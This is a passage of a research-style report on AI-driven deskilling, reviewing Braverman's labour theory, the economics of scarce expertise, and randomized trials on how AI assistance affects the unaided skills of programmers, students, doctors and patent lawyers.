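# Who gains when others lose skills through offloading work to AI

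## Skill, offloading and what makes expertise valuable

People who hand work to artificial intelligence (AI) often produce more and better work than they would alone, but some lose the ability to do that work without AI, or never gain it. Economists, sociologists and medical educators have studied this, mostly under the name "deskilling", and have focused mostly on the people who lose out. Others may benefit, including colleagues who kept the skill, employers, clients or the companies that sell the AI. Somebody still has to check what the AI produces, even if many people lose the skill.

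Suppose two patent lawyers at the same firm both use an AI drafting assistant. One has drafted applications for fifteen years and the other for one, but a partner who compares their drafts cannot tell who wrote which. Then, while the assistant is down, a client calls to ask how broadly to word a claim (the sentence that defines what a patent covers). The senior lawyer can answer from experience, but the junior lawyer has to call back later.

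The pair is invented, but there is some evidence for the pattern. *AI improved patent drafts, but lasting skill gains depended on experience* (Nordqvist, 2026) describes an experiment in which David Autor, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), and six Google researchers followed 133 patent lawyers for three months. Access to AI improved the drafts, but it was mostly the experienced lawyers whose judgment later improved when they worked without it. The experiment does not show that the juniors got worse.

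Offloading means handing to AI all or part of a task that a person would otherwise do. Assisted performance is the quality or speed of what a person produces with AI, and unaided skill is what the person can still do without it. The two lawyers match in assisted performance but differ sharply in unaided skill. Since the partner normally sees only their drafts, the difference can go unnoticed for a long time, even by the junior lawyer. In an interview, Autor warned young professionals to beware of "the illusion of competence" (reported in Lichtenberg, 2026, *The economist behind the ‘China shock’ says AI is a paradoxical ‘skill-disequalizer’*).

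Researchers usually report effects of this kind in standard deviations (SD), a unit based on how widely scores are spread, so that they can compare results across different tests. Nordqvist reports that AI raised drafting quality in the patent experiment by 0.38 SD after 90 days. If scores follow a bell curve, that would lift an average draft above about 65 of every 100 drafts written without AI.

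### Deskilled jobs and deskilled people

"Deskilling" has an older meaning that concerns jobs. Harry Braverman, who trained as a coppersmith and later ran a socialist publishing house, argued in *Labor and Monopoly Capital* (1974) that modern management developed by taking knowledge away from skilled workers, and that employers had good financial reasons to do this.

The machinist is the book's most fully worked-out example. In the late nineteenth century a machinist started from a drawing and decided how to cut the metal. Frederick Winslow Taylor, the engineer behind "scientific management", counted twelve variables in the operation of a lathe alone, including the hardness of the metal, the shape of the tool and the depth of the cut. Taylor began experimenting in 1880 and continued for twenty-six years, running at least 30,000 tests and using more than 800,000 pounds of iron and steel. The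 tests produced a slide rule that gave the best combination of settings for each step, and from then on Taylor's machinists followed instructions.

Braverman saw a general method here. Management first gathers the craft knowledge that workers carry in their heads. It then separates "conception" from "execution", so that planners decide how the work is done and shop-floor workers carry it out. Finally, it uses its monopoly of the knowledge to dictate each step. The motives were control and cost. An employer who hires a craftsman for a whole job pays a craftsman's rate even for the easy parts, but splitting up the job allows the employer to give most of it to lower-paid workers. Charles Babbage had made this point in 1832, and Taylor openly said that the system would reach its full potential when almost all the machines had operators "of smaller calibre and attainments, and who are therefore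 cheaper".

This is the deskilling of a job, a change in the work that lets less skilled people do it. Taylor defended it by complaining that sympathy for the machinist overlooks the labourer, who now gets to do much of a machinist's work at better pay than digging dirt. Braverman granted that this argument has force while industry is growing, but thought it hid the longer trend, in which newcomers from the farms took the simplified jobs as they found them and, after a few generations, people's idea of what counts as "skill" had sunk.

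Critics have replied that Braverman made too much of deskilling and too little of reskilling, and left out workers' own struggles over how they work. Mikamoto, in *Real Subsumption and AI*, thinks many of them read Braverman's book too narrowly. Following the sociologist John Bellamy Foster, Mikamoto takes its thesis to be about polarization, in which a few people keep the planning and the knowledge while many are left with simple tasks. The book supports this reading, since it describes employers reserving special training for a minority and freeing them from simple labour. Unlike a theory of general decline, a theory of polarization implies that some employees gain.

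A job can be deskilled without the worker forgetting anything. The first machinists to work under the planning office presumably still knew how to set a lathe, but they no longer had occasion to do it, and they lost much of their bargaining power as a result. A person is deskilled when their unaided skill falls or never develops, which can happen while the job stays as demanding as ever. The junior patent lawyer's job still calls for judgment about claims, and clients still pay for that judgment.

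AI also differs from Taylor's system in where the knowledge ends up. Taylor's rules were written down, and managers could read them. Modern AI learns from examples and picks up know-how that nobody wrote down. Autor and Thompson observe in *Beyond Job Displacement* that it can almost never pass that know-how on to people in explicit form. So when a lawyer's skill fades through offloading, the firm's managers have not necessarily acquired it, and possibly no person has.

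Losing a skill also differs from never acquiring it, and medicine has the clearest terms for the difference. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* uses "deskilling" only for the erosion of a capability that a clinician already has. It uses "never-skilling" for the failure to develop one because AI has displaced the thinking that would have built it. A third term, "mis-skilling", covers people who absorb the AI's mistakes and end up with distorted skills. Since economists tend to use "deskilling" loosely, in this report the deskilling of a person covers both loss and non-acquisition, and the text specifies which one is meant where it matters.

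The difference between losing a skill and never learning it matters first for detection. *AI as Teammate* (2026), a paper on medical training, describes the loss of an existing skill as the most visible kind of skill failure, because a person who used to pass an assessment now does worse on it. In principle it is also the simplest to treat, by restoring the practice that the AI displaced. Someone who never had the skill has no earlier score for comparison and no former practice to restore.

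Age doesn't neatly separate experts from beginners. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* points out that a clinician with long general experience can still be close to a beginner in an unfamiliar kind of case. Much the same would be true of a senior patent lawyer who moves from mechanical devices to gene editing.

### Why air traffic controllers earn more than crossing guards

People who keep a skill that others lose do not automatically become more valuable. *Expertise* (Autor and Thompson, 2026) defines expertise as the knowledge or competency that a particular goal requires. According to the paper, expertise is economically relevant only if the goal has market value and the expertise is scarce.

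They illustrate this with two jobs. The median crossing guard in the United States earns $36,370 a year, and the median air traffic controller earns $137,380. The work is broadly the same, as Autor (2024) had already argued in *Applying AI to Rebuild Middle Class Jobs*, since both make rapid decisions that keep vehicles from killing people. Both jobs therefore easily meet the first condition, and the pay gap does not mean that people value children at crossings less than airline passengers.

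The difference lies in scarcity. An air traffic controller needs years of education and an apprenticeship on the job, while most US states require no formal training for crossing guards. Most controllers could fill in for a guard, but not the reverse. Almost any adult can compete for the guard's job, which holds the wage down, whereas the controller's training keeps most competitors out. In Autor and Thompson's terms, expertise earns a wage premium largely because it acts as a barrier to entry.

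The comparison illustrates the two conditions very well, but it is rough evidence. The two jobs also differ in hours, strain and how many people a single mistake can kill, and any of these might account for part of the gap.

Either condition can fail while the other holds. *Automation, New Work, & Human Expertise* (Autor, 2024) gives card tricks as an example of a skill that mostly fails the first, since few people can do them well but few will pay to watch. Water fails the second. In the old puzzle about water and diamonds, water is vital but cheap because there is so much of it, while diamonds are expensive even though people can do without them.

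Autor lists spell-checking, along with typesetting and fur-trapping, among the skills that once commanded a substantial premium. Readers still want correctly spelled text, and good human spellers may well be rarer than they were. But software now supplies correct spelling in unlimited quantities, so no employer pays extra for a person who can do it unaided. For a skill to earn a premium, the means of reaching its goal must be scarce, and machines count towards the supply. A skill can therefore become rarer among people while becoming less scarce in the market.

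### Rank, scarcity and dependence

People who say that skilled people will profit when everyone else offloads work to AI tend to confuse three separate gains.

Suppose most lawyers at the firm let their unaided drafting slip and the senior lawyer does not. She now stands higher among her colleagues, who come to her when the assistant fails. If the firm sets salaries by years of service, her pay stays the same. Her gain is in relative position. It may bring her esteem, a safer job or even a partnership that would otherwise have gone to someone else. She would earn more as a partner, but the partnership itself pays no more than it did before.

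Suppose instead that rival firms also need lawyers who can draft unaided, find too few of them, and bid against each other. Her pay rises because the price of the skill has risen. Economists call this extra pay a scarcity premium, the amount that a skill earns because fewer people have it relative to demand. The premium therefore depends on demand as well as on how many people have the skill. If the number of lawyers with the skill falls by a fifth while demand for it falls by two fifths, her pay is more likely to fall than to rise.

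The company that sells the drafting assistant may also gain, even if it has no skill in patent law. Once the juniors cannot work without the tool, the firm will accept a higher subscription price before it cancels. This extra income comes from customers' dependence on the product, so the seller would earn it even if no lawyer anywhere had kept the skill, and might then earn more.

Only the rise in the price of the senior lawyer's skill is a scarcity premium. The distinction matters because evidence for one gain is easily mistaken for evidence for another. If skilled workers report in a survey that colleagues respect them more, that is weak evidence about their wages. Similarly, a jump in an AI company's revenue doesn't show whether human experts are doing well.

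### Whether anyone will still want unaided skill

AI is a substitute for a skill if it lowers demand for that skill, and a complement if it raises demand. The same tool can be a complement for some workers and a substitute for others. In an example from Autor and Thompson, basic coding is a side task for senior software engineers, so an AI that does it frees them for design and makes their expertise more valuable. Basic coding was the main skill junior engineers had to sell, so the same AI reduces demand for their work. The two economists find a similar split in four decades of US wage data on earlier automation, where the effect on pay depended on whether machines took over the simpler or the more expert tasks of an occupation.

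One should be careful with measures of AI exposure, which record how much an occupation's tasks overlap with what AI can do. A high score indicates that AI will affect the work, but not whether it will act as a substitute or a complement.

An externality is a cost or benefit of someone's choice that falls on other people and that no price reflects. If a firm saves money by letting its junior lawyers offload everything to AI, and other firms later find fewer trained lawyers to hire, those firms bear part of the cost.

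By late 2026 the strongest AI systems can carry out long tasks with little supervision. They often finish programming jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they have solved mathematical problems that had been open for decades. An AI that learns from examples does not need explicit rules. Conventional software did, and experts cannot fully state the rules they follow, so work that relies on judgment used to seem safer from automation. AI could now make a patent lawyer's expertise less valuable, as spell-checking software did with skill at spelling.

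Demand for unaided skill might survive for two obvious reasons. The first is that AI systems fail. *Managing the Human Fallback* (2026) studies the ability that people need when an AI system breaks down, and notes that more reliable systems erode that ability. Unaided skill kept for such breakdowns is fallback skill, and how much of it employers will pay for depends on how often the AI fails and how much damage each failure does. The second reason is that someone may have to check whether a draft, a diagnosis or a program is right. Verification capacity is the amount of AI output that competent people can check with the time and money available. Whether a checker needs enough skill to have done the work alone probably varies by field.

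Neither source of demand is guaranteed to last. Autor and Thompson recall that in chess and Go, teams of a human and a machine briefly beat both humans and machines playing alone. Then the machines improved, and the human partner had nothing to add. They suspect that customer service may be going the same way. They are highly confident that most adults will still work for a living in 2030, in jobs not fundamentally different from today's. They are less certain about 2040 and 2050, and a lawyer who starts now and needs fifteen years to acquire a senior colleague's judgment won't have it until 2041.

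## What offloading does to people's unaided skill

A junior patent lawyer develops the judgment of a senior colleague mainly by drafting claims and learning what is wrong with them. Wording a claim makes her recall the rules and choose between them. A partner strikes out a phrase because a competitor could easily design around it. She works out why the phrase failed, then has to remember the lesson in her next application, where the case looks a little different. After a few hundred rounds, she notices such problems while still writing the sentence.

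Psychologists distinguish performance, what someone can do during practice, from learning, the change that lasts after a delay and carries over to different conditions. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026), a review of the evidence on AI, explains that one often improves without the other. Practice that feels harder because people have to recall things and catch their own mistakes often produces more durable learning than practice that goes smoothly. The memory psychologists Elizabeth and Robert Bjork call such obstacles "desirable difficulties".

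If an AI assistant drafts the claim, the lawyer doesn't attempt it herself and so makes no errors of her own. The partner then corrects a phrase she never chose, which teaches her less about her own thinking. She also gets less practice. Established skills can fade from lack of practice too, because a procedure that goes unused for a long time becomes harder to recall, and people perform it more slowly and less reliably.

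AI can still help people learn, because ordinary practice is often poor. Partners are busy, feedback arrives late, and a beginner may never see a good draft. An assistant can supply an explanation or a model answer within seconds. Researchers have to test people without the AI to find out whether the help outweighs the harm.

### Programmers, consultants and pupils who learned less

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, asked 52 programmers to learn Trio, a package of ready-made Python code for running several operations at once. All of them regularly wrote Python, but none had used Trio. They had up to 35 minutes for two tasks, and a randomly chosen half had a chat assistant that could write complete, correct code for both. Everyone then took a 27-point quiz without AI. Those who had the assistant scored about four points lower on average (0.74 SD), and they had not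 finished the tasks significantly faster.

The gap was widest on questions about finding bugs. Programmers without AI ran into more errors and had to fix them alone, and Shen and Tamkin attribute much of these programmers' learning to that experience. The explanation fits the theory well, although the breakdown by type of question was exploratory.

Shen and Tamkin also watched the screen recordings and grouped people by how they used the assistant. Twelve programmers relied on it to write or repair their code, and their groups averaged below 40% on the quiz. Another twelve asked for explanations, either instead of code or along with it, and their groups averaged 65% or more. Two of these twelve let the assistant write the code and then questioned it until they understood the result. They averaged 86%, compared with 39% for the four who pasted the code in and moved on. Two people are too few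 to prove much, and everyone chose their own method, so the keener learners may have chosen the better ones.

Management consultants did much better data science work with AI but apparently learned nothing extra from it. *Generative AI and the Temporary Upskilling of Knowledge Workers*, by Wiles, Krayer and colleagues, reports a randomized trial at the Boston Consulting Group. Some consultants received ChatGPT and 20 minutes of training in it, while a control group trained on Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. Each consultant then attempted two 90-minute tasks that the firm would normally give to a data scientist and that ChatGPT could not solve alone. The ChatGPT group outscored the control group by 49 percentage points in coding, 20 in statistics and 17 in prediction, on a scale set by the scores of real data scientists.

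Afterwards everyone answered technical questions without ChatGPT, and Wiles and colleagues found no evidence that the ChatGPT group knew more. They compare the AI to an exoskeleton, which makes its wearer stronger only while it is on. The consultants with ChatGPT were also worse than the others at guessing which problems it could solve. The sample size is unclear, since the paper gives 573 consultants in the abstract, 986 in the introduction and 487 who submitted work for scoring. The finding is about people not acquiring a new skill, rather than losing one they already had.

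Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, tested a much shorter exposure on many more people. In three randomized trials, 1,222 online participants spent about 15 minutes on fractions or reading questions. Some had OpenAI's GPT-5 in a sidebar, preloaded with the solutions, so they could type "answer?" and copy the reply. Then the sidebar disappeared without warning, and everyone got three more problems to solve alone.

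In the first fractions trial, the AI group solved 57% of the final problems and the control group solved 74%. Liu and colleagues had excluded people who could not do basic fractions, but in the AI group such people could pass by copying answers. For the second trial, they screened everyone with a pretest before the AI was available. The gap shrank to 0.20 SD, with the AI group solving 71% and the control group 77%. The AI group skipped slightly more problems, but the difference was not statistically significant. In the reading trial, the AI group scored 76% and skipped 8% of the problems, while the control group scored 89% and skipped 1%.

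The control group was better prepared, because they had just worked through about a dozen problems and seen the correct solution after each mistake. The AI group would not have forgotten fractions in fifteen minutes, but they may have been less willing to try. Liu and colleagues suggest that instant answers change people's sense of how long a problem should take, which makes normal effort feel excessive, and that people who never struggle alone don't find out what they are capable of. Both are reasonable guesses, but the trials did not test them. Participants earned the same whatever they answered, so they lost nothing by skipping a problem. Someone with more at stake, such as a lawyer with a client on the phone, would probably try harder.

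*Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Hamsa Bastani and colleagues, 2025), which Fan summarizes, provides stronger evidence from a trial with about a thousand high-school mathematics students. Students with a plain GPT-4 chatbot scored 48% higher on practice problems than students without AI, but 17% lower on a later exam that they took alone. Another group used the same model, instructed to give hints and withhold solutions. These students scored 127% higher than the control group on practice problems, and their exam scores were not detectably lower. Because the researchers assigned the versions, the trial is better evidence than the screen recordings that the tool's design matters.

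Most of these tests came soon after people used AI. Fan also describes André Barcaui's *ChatGPT as a cognitive crutch* (2025), an experiment with 120 students that included a surprise test 45 days later. Students who had studied with unrestricted ChatGPT scored eleven percentage points lower than those who had studied in the traditional way.

### Students and writers who learned more

Several randomized trials have found the opposite, and they deserve just as much weight.

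In *Coach not crutch*, Lira, Rogers and colleagues (2025) gave 2,238 people a badly written cover letter to improve, then a short lesson on five principles of good professional writing. One group then practised on another letter with an AI tool that instantly rewrote it, a second group practised alone, and a third didn't practise. Everyone then rewrote a new letter without AI. People who had practised with the tool had typed only about a quarter as much during practice as those who had practised alone, but they scored 0.38 SD higher. A day later the advantage was 0.41 SD.

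In a further experiment, people who only saw an AI-written letter, with no chance to practise, improved as much as those who practised with the tool. Apparently people could learn more while doing less because a good example taught them more than another attempt of their own would have. Practising alone was a weak comparison, since people who had done it wrote no better a day later than those who had not practised. A third experiment, with 2,997 people, used a stronger comparison and found that practice with AI improved writing more than personal feedback from professional editors, who had 25 years of experience on average.

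GPT-4o, an AI model, graded the letters on the same principles that the tool applied, so people could have scored higher by imitating the tool. But human readers who had to pick the letter more likely to win an interview also favoured the AI group, by a modest margin.

Ordinary chatbots have helped students too. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) gave 211 undergraduates at Middlebury College in Vermont up to 35 minutes to learn and write an essay about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing. A randomly chosen half could use any AI tool. On a test without AI immediately afterwards, this half scored 6.7 percentage points (0.27 SD) higher, and a week later they were still 5.1 points ahead. Their second essays, written without AI, were also clearer and more relevant to the question.

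An earlier draft of the study, which Contractor and Reyes prepared for a National Bureau of Economic Research conference in March 2026, has slightly different figures. It describes the same experiment, so the two versions count as one study in favour of AI.

The students with AI spent 12% less time writing and 10% more time reading and searching. Students who mainly asked the AI to explain things kept their test gains. Those who mainly had it write for them produced better essays in the first session but lost that improvement when they had to write alone. AI access also led to more rule-breaking on the first test, although Contractor and Reyes calculate that this accounts for at most a modest share of the gain.

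Daniel Schwarcz, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, described a trial with law students on the American Arbitration Association's podcast *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?*. The results surprised the people running it. Second- and third-year students read a fixed set of legal materials and summarized the rules they contained. Half used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and were told to check its summary against the sources and ask it follow-up questions. Then, without AI, all the students answered multiple-choice questions and applied the rules to a new situation.

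The AI group did better than the other group when the students had to work without AI, although Schwarcz and his colleagues had predicted that it would struggle. The AI group had also written better summaries earlier, and its later advantage disappeared once the researchers adjusted for the quality of those summaries. Schwarcz infers that AI helped the students understand the rules, and that they retained this understanding when they worked alone. He remains cautious about letting first-year students use AI, and says that the experiment cannot show long-term effects.

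*Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (Li, Bray and colleagues, 2026) is the largest trial to find that AI helped students learn, with 7,200 students. Instructors designed AI aids such as practice tutors, role-playing exercises and coaches that answer with questions, each for their own classes. Li and colleagues then randomly chose which classes would introduce the aids immediately and which would wait a term. They compared each class with its own past results on supervised exams where students could not use AI. Scores rose by 0.26 SD in the class-level analysis and by 0.32 SD in the student-level analysis.

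The uncertainty range for the class-level estimate is 0.02 to 0.51 SD, so the true benefit could be tiny or very large. Li and colleagues credit the instructors' freedom to design their own tools, and contrast this with negative results from tools that researchers or administrators had imposed. *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring on Student Performance and Engagement*, by Jing Liu, Tracy Sweet and colleagues (2026), tested one of these imposed tools, an AI tutor built into university courses. This is a different team from the one that ran the fractions trials. Li and colleagues may be right about the instructors, but they did not randomly assign anyone to an imposed tool. Most of their instructors also chose to make students attempt a problem and explain their reasoning before getting an answer, which could explain the gains regardless of who designed the tool.

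However, even an AI tool that coaches students can produce only small gains. *One Click Away* describes a two-year trial of Khanmigo, an AI tutor from the education charity Khan Academy, in 18 Tennessee middle schools. The researchers set it to coach students without giving them answers. Mathematics scores rose by only 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations over a school year, similar to the gains from Khan Academy practice without AI.

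### Doctors and pilots with skills to lose

The people in these trials were mostly learning something new. The loss of an existing skill is harder to study, because researchers need experienced workers who still sometimes work without AI and a record of how well those workers did before AI arrived.

Colonoscopy offers all of these. A doctor uses a camera to check the bowel for growths that could become cancerous, and an AI system can mark suspicious spots on the screen. A standard measure of skill is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a common type of precancerous growth.

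Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, reports that the study compared 795 examinations done without AI in the three months before the centres introduced it with 648 done without AI in the three months after. The detection rate for growths fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. If the doctors really had become less skilled, this drop is worrying, because finding growths gives doctors a chance to prevent cancer.

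But the study compares two periods without assigning doctors or patients at random. Patients in the second period may have had fewer growths to find. Once AI was available, doctors may also have used it on the patients they considered most at risk, leaving lower-risk patients for the examinations without it. Budzyń and colleagues still found a decline after adjusting for several differences, but they could not adjust for differences they had not recorded. Three months on either side is also too short to rule out seasonal or other temporary changes.

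A newer study found no such decline. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before AI, with AI, and after its removal. It measured the share of examinations that found at least one polyp of five millimetres or more. For less experienced doctors, the share was 31.9% before AI, 39.5% with it and 36.3% afterwards. Adjusted for differences between patients, the last figure was practically the same as the first. For experienced doctors, the share was 28.3%, 26.7% and 27.2%, with no significant change at any point.

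Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors worked without AI on some patients while still using it on others, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it altogether. If both results are right, the decline might be a lapse in attention that passes once doctors know that only they are checking the screen. Or the experienced Norwegians may never have relied on the AI, since they found no more polyps with it than without it.

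The Norwegian study does not rule out a real loss. For the experienced doctors, the range of uncertainty includes a fall from 28% to about 23%, nearly as large as the Polish decline. Three of the seven less experienced doctors performed at most 25 examinations in the last phase.

Training with AI may even help beginners in endoscopy. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) retrospectively reviewed the independent work of six doctors in Krakow and found that those who had trained with AI did better work. With only six doctors, ordinary differences in talent could easily produce this result.

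Airline pilots have relied on autopilots for decades. In 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration warned airlines that flight data showed an increase in hand-flying errors. It urged them to let pilots practise flying by hand on ordinary flights when conditions allowed.

When pilots rely on automation, the thinking that manual flight requires may be more at risk than hand flying itself. Stephen Casner and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, put sixteen airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator and varied how much automation they could use. The pilots' control of the aircraft and their scanning of the instruments were mostly intact, even when they said they seldom practised. They had more trouble keeping track of their position without a map display, deciding what to do next and recognizing that an instrument had failed. Pilots whose minds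 wandered more while the automation was flying tended to do worse on these tasks.

The study had a small sample, sixteen pilots in a simulator, and no record of how well they had flown years earlier. The split between control and thinking is still instructive, because a lawyer or programmer who offloads work to AI mostly gives up thinking.

### What separates harm from benefit

Much of the evidence fits the most popular explanation, which is that people learn when they ask AI to explain things and fail to learn when they let it do the work. In the second fractions trial, 61% of the AI group said they had mainly asked for answers, and these people later solved 65% of the problems alone. Those who had asked for hints solved 76%, almost the same as the control group. The programmers and the Middlebury students show a similar divide.

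But in each of these cases, people chose how to use the AI. The fractions groups had similar pretest scores, which makes a difference in ability less likely, but people who ask for hints may care more about understanding. Fan distinguishes the kind of help a system offers from the thinking its user does. A student can copy down hints without thinking about them, or study a full solution line by line. Three experiments in her review randomly assigned the kind of help, but none randomly assigned the thinking.

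More effort isn't always better, either. The cover-letter writers learned from a finished example with hardly any effort. Fischer, Rau and Rilke tested the common advice to try first and ask the AI later in a randomized experiment with 334 university students preparing for an exam. Students with an AI tutor scored 0.23 SD higher than students who had only the textbook. Students who could use the tutor from the start did 0.21 SD better than those who first had to read on their own. Making people work unaided first can apparently waste their time if they don't yet understand what they are reading.

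Worked examples probably help most when people know what to look for. The cover-letter writers had just taken a lesson on five principles, and the AI's letter showed them those principles in use. The law students had instructions to check the AI's summary against the sources. The consultants had training in how to use ChatGPT, but many had never written code, so they may have learned little from a correct program about why it worked. Experience in a related field does not remove the problem. The programmers in the Trio experiment were all beginners in Trio, and they scored lower with AI at every level of coding experience.

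The measured effect of AI on learning also depends on what the people without AI were doing. In the fractions trials, they got useful practice with corrections, and AI users fell behind. In the cover-letter experiment, they practised without feedback and learned nothing measurable, and AI users came out ahead. Each result compares AI with one particular alternative, so neither establishes its effect on learning in general. A firm whose partners carefully correct every draft has more to lose from an AI assistant than a firm whose juniors get no feedback.

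Some of the disagreement comes from testing different skills. The law students used AI to summarize legal materials, and the researchers then tested whether they could apply the rules, but not whether they could summarize new materials alone. So the trial shows that AI helped them learn one area of law, but not whether it weakened their ability to work out the next area without help. Schwarcz says he mainly tries to teach this ability, because students forget most of the rules anyway.

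The delay before the test explains less than one might expect. The benefits for writers lasted at least a day and those for Middlebury students a week, while Barcaui found harm after 45 days. These were different people doing different tasks, so the results don't establish that gains fade and losses last. Settling that would require testing the same learners at each interval.

*Making AI Tutoring Productive* (Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to isolating what makes an AI tutor useful. Some pupils had to get three mathematics problems right in a row before moving on. This rule led more pupils to get three in a row, but did not by itself improve their results on a delayed test. Results were most encouraging when the routine included an AI tutor that helped pupils after a mistake, before they tried again. Even these gains were marginally significant and appeared mainly on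 material the pupils had practised.

On balance, the evidence suggests that people who hand over a whole task and never examine the result usually learn less than they would from decent practice. Those who use AI to understand a task can learn as much as they would have without it, and sometimes more. The case that offloading does lasting damage to skills people already have is much weaker and relies heavily on one study of 19 doctors.

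### Losses over years

The experiments mostly last for minutes or weeks, far less than a decades-long career. Even the 19-university trial included few classes in a second or third term of AI use, so Li and colleagues cannot say whether the gains persist. Liu and colleagues tested people immediately after removing the AI and do not know whether the effect would last even a few hours.

Longer records are difficult to interpret. Pedersen and colleagues discuss a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, in which doctors' detection rates without AI held steady after their hospital introduced it. But doctors also gain experience in three years, which could hide a loss of skill due to AI. After ChatGPT appeared, students on an online learning platform that Fan describes spent less time on problems that AI could solve. Their scores rose on unsupervised work and fell on supervised tests of what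 they remembered. One would expect this pattern if students were offloading their homework, but other things also changed in those years.

AI companies have far more data on how people use their products, but those data do not show what users can do alone. According to Fan, Anthropic classified about 47% of some 575,000 student conversations with its assistant as direct requests with little further engagement, though some of those students may have studied the answers carefully. Fan proposes linking consenting users' conversation records to tests they later take without AI, and says she knows of no system that does this on a large scale.

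The tools have also changed. Most of these experiments used chat assistants that respond only when asked, and some programmers in the Trio experiment spent several minutes writing a single question. Shen and Tamkin think this effort may have helped them learn, and they expect larger losses with agents that need fewer instructions. When an agent finishes a whole programming job alone, a junior programmer has far fewer errors to fix.

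## Which workers lose skill and which keep it

Most of these experiments report an average for everyone who used AI, which can hide that some people learned a lot while others fell behind. *Does AI Assistance Enhance or Erode Expertise?* (Autor, Rodchenko and colleagues, 2026) is more useful here because it compared experienced patent lawyers with beginners. It tested the lawyers both with and without AI over three months, during which some of them used AI in their ordinary work.

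### What happened to the patent lawyers

*Google과 NBER이 공개한 특허변호사 133명과 AI의 협업 실험 결과* (Park, 2026), a detailed Korean summary of the paper, describes the trial. The researchers asked 24 law firms that regularly handle Google's patents to take part, and 11 agreed. The firms put forward 156 lawyers, of whom 133 completed the preliminaries. The researchers randomly assigned 90 of them to use InFlow, a drafting assistant that Google had not yet released, and left the other 43 with their usual legal software. InFlow could rewrite a sentence, add a passage where the lawyer wanted one, comment on a draft as an editor or an expert might, and check the document for inconsistencies.

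After 10 days and again after 90, the lawyers drafted part of a patent application for an imaginary invention, working from an inventor's notes and drawings. Only the AI group could use InFlow, and that group's drafts were better by 0.34 SD at 10 days and 0.38 SD at 90, so most of the benefit apparently came within the first 10 days. Juniors, defined as lawyers with less than seven years' experience, gained more than seniors.

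Then both groups took a test without AI. The lawyers received a patent application full of errors, corrected five parts of it, including the claims, and wrote five to ten comments on its strengths and weaknesses. Patent lawyers often correct one another's drafts this way, a practice they call redlining. Among other things, they look for "patent profanity", careless words such as "must" or "essential" that needlessly narrow what the patent protects. If an application calls a hinge essential, a competitor can leave out the hinge and argue that the patent doesn't cover its product. Two lawyers from an outside firm graded each review without knowing who had used AI.

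Seniors who had worked with AI for three months scored 0.45 standard deviations higher on this review than seniors who had not. If scores follow a bell curve, the average senior with AI experience would outscore about 67% of seniors without it. Juniors who had worked with AI did no better on average than other juniors. More of the juniors with AI experience had strong scores, but more also had weak ones, according to *Does better work always mean better workers?*, a Google Research summary by Autor and Tanya Rodchenko.

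Autor told Lichtenberg that AI looks like "a performance equalizer, but a skill-disequalizer". The juniors' drafts moved closer to the seniors' with AI, but the seniors had pulled further ahead in work done without it.

The trial compared these juniors with others who spent the same three months learning the job in the ordinary way, so both groups may have improved. People can fall behind without forgetting anything if others learn faster. If the result is right, the seniors' lead grew because they improved, and it could have grown without any decline among their junior colleagues.

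### Seven juniors without AI

Ninety-one lawyers completed the final review. Park reports that only 24 were juniors, and only seven of those had worked without AI. The finding about juniors therefore compares 17 people who had worked with AI to seven who had not.

There were very few juniors. If scores within each group vary by about one SD, the margin of error on the juniors' result is roughly plus or minus 0.9 SD, so they could have gained as much as the seniors or lost a great deal. The same rough calculation for the 67 seniors gives a margin of about 0.5 SD, slightly more than their measured gain. Adjusting for factors such as differences between firms may shrink both margins. Even so, the claim that AI widened the skill gap depends on the difference between the two results, which is less certain than either result. Three or four unusually good or bad reviews could also explain the scatter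 in the juniors' scores.

*AI & Expertise research with patent lawyers* (Autor, 2025), the trial's preregistered plan, allowed for a much larger trial, with up to 350 participants and a review test at both the start and the end. In Park's account, the lawyers took the test only at the end. Without an early score, nobody can tell how much any one lawyer improved. The trial therefore relies on random assignment to make the groups alike at the outset, which works much less well with seven people than with hundreds.

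Nearly a third of the lawyers had also dropped out by the time of the review. The rate was 31% with AI and 33% without it, so access to the tool probably didn't cause people to leave. But the juniors who found time to finish may not have been typical.

I would be more confident in the seven-year line if the public version of the plan had contained it.

The plan mentions "junior and expert" lawyers but doesn't define them by years of experience. Google's in-house lawyers recommended a cutoff of seven years because it is customary in the profession. That is a reasonable basis, but the random assignment had split each firm's lawyers at that firm's median experience. With so few juniors, moving the cutoff by a year or two might change the result.

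The choice of test may also have favoured the seniors. Autor and colleagues regard redlining as close to the work that senior lawyers normally do without AI. Juniors spend more of their time drafting, and the trial did not test how well anyone could draft alone after three months with InFlow. An AI wrote the faulty application, so lawyers who had spent months correcting AI text may have known what to look for, which is a useful skill but a narrower one than legal judgment. This can't fully explain the seniors' advantage, because the juniors had seen plenty of AI text too.

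Lichtenberg reports that Google ran the study, paid the direct costs, supplied the tool and employed six of the seven authors. The firms also draft patents for Google, so they had a reason to please it. According to the registered plan, the AI group was twice the size of the other partly because of Google's "user acquisition goals". Google would welcome a finding that drafts improved and seniors got sharper, but it has no obvious motive to invent a disappointing result about juniors. Blind grading also gives some protection against favouritism.

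A more serious limitation may be that the tools have improved since the trial, which ran from May 2025 to February 2026. Law360's *Tech In-House Attys Say AI Rivals Humans At Writing Patents* reports that current and former in-house lawyers from Google and Meta described blind tests in which experienced attorneys often preferred the AI's drafts. A junior who starts work now may find less to correct in a draft, and so learn less from correcting it.

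### Practice may matter more than seniority

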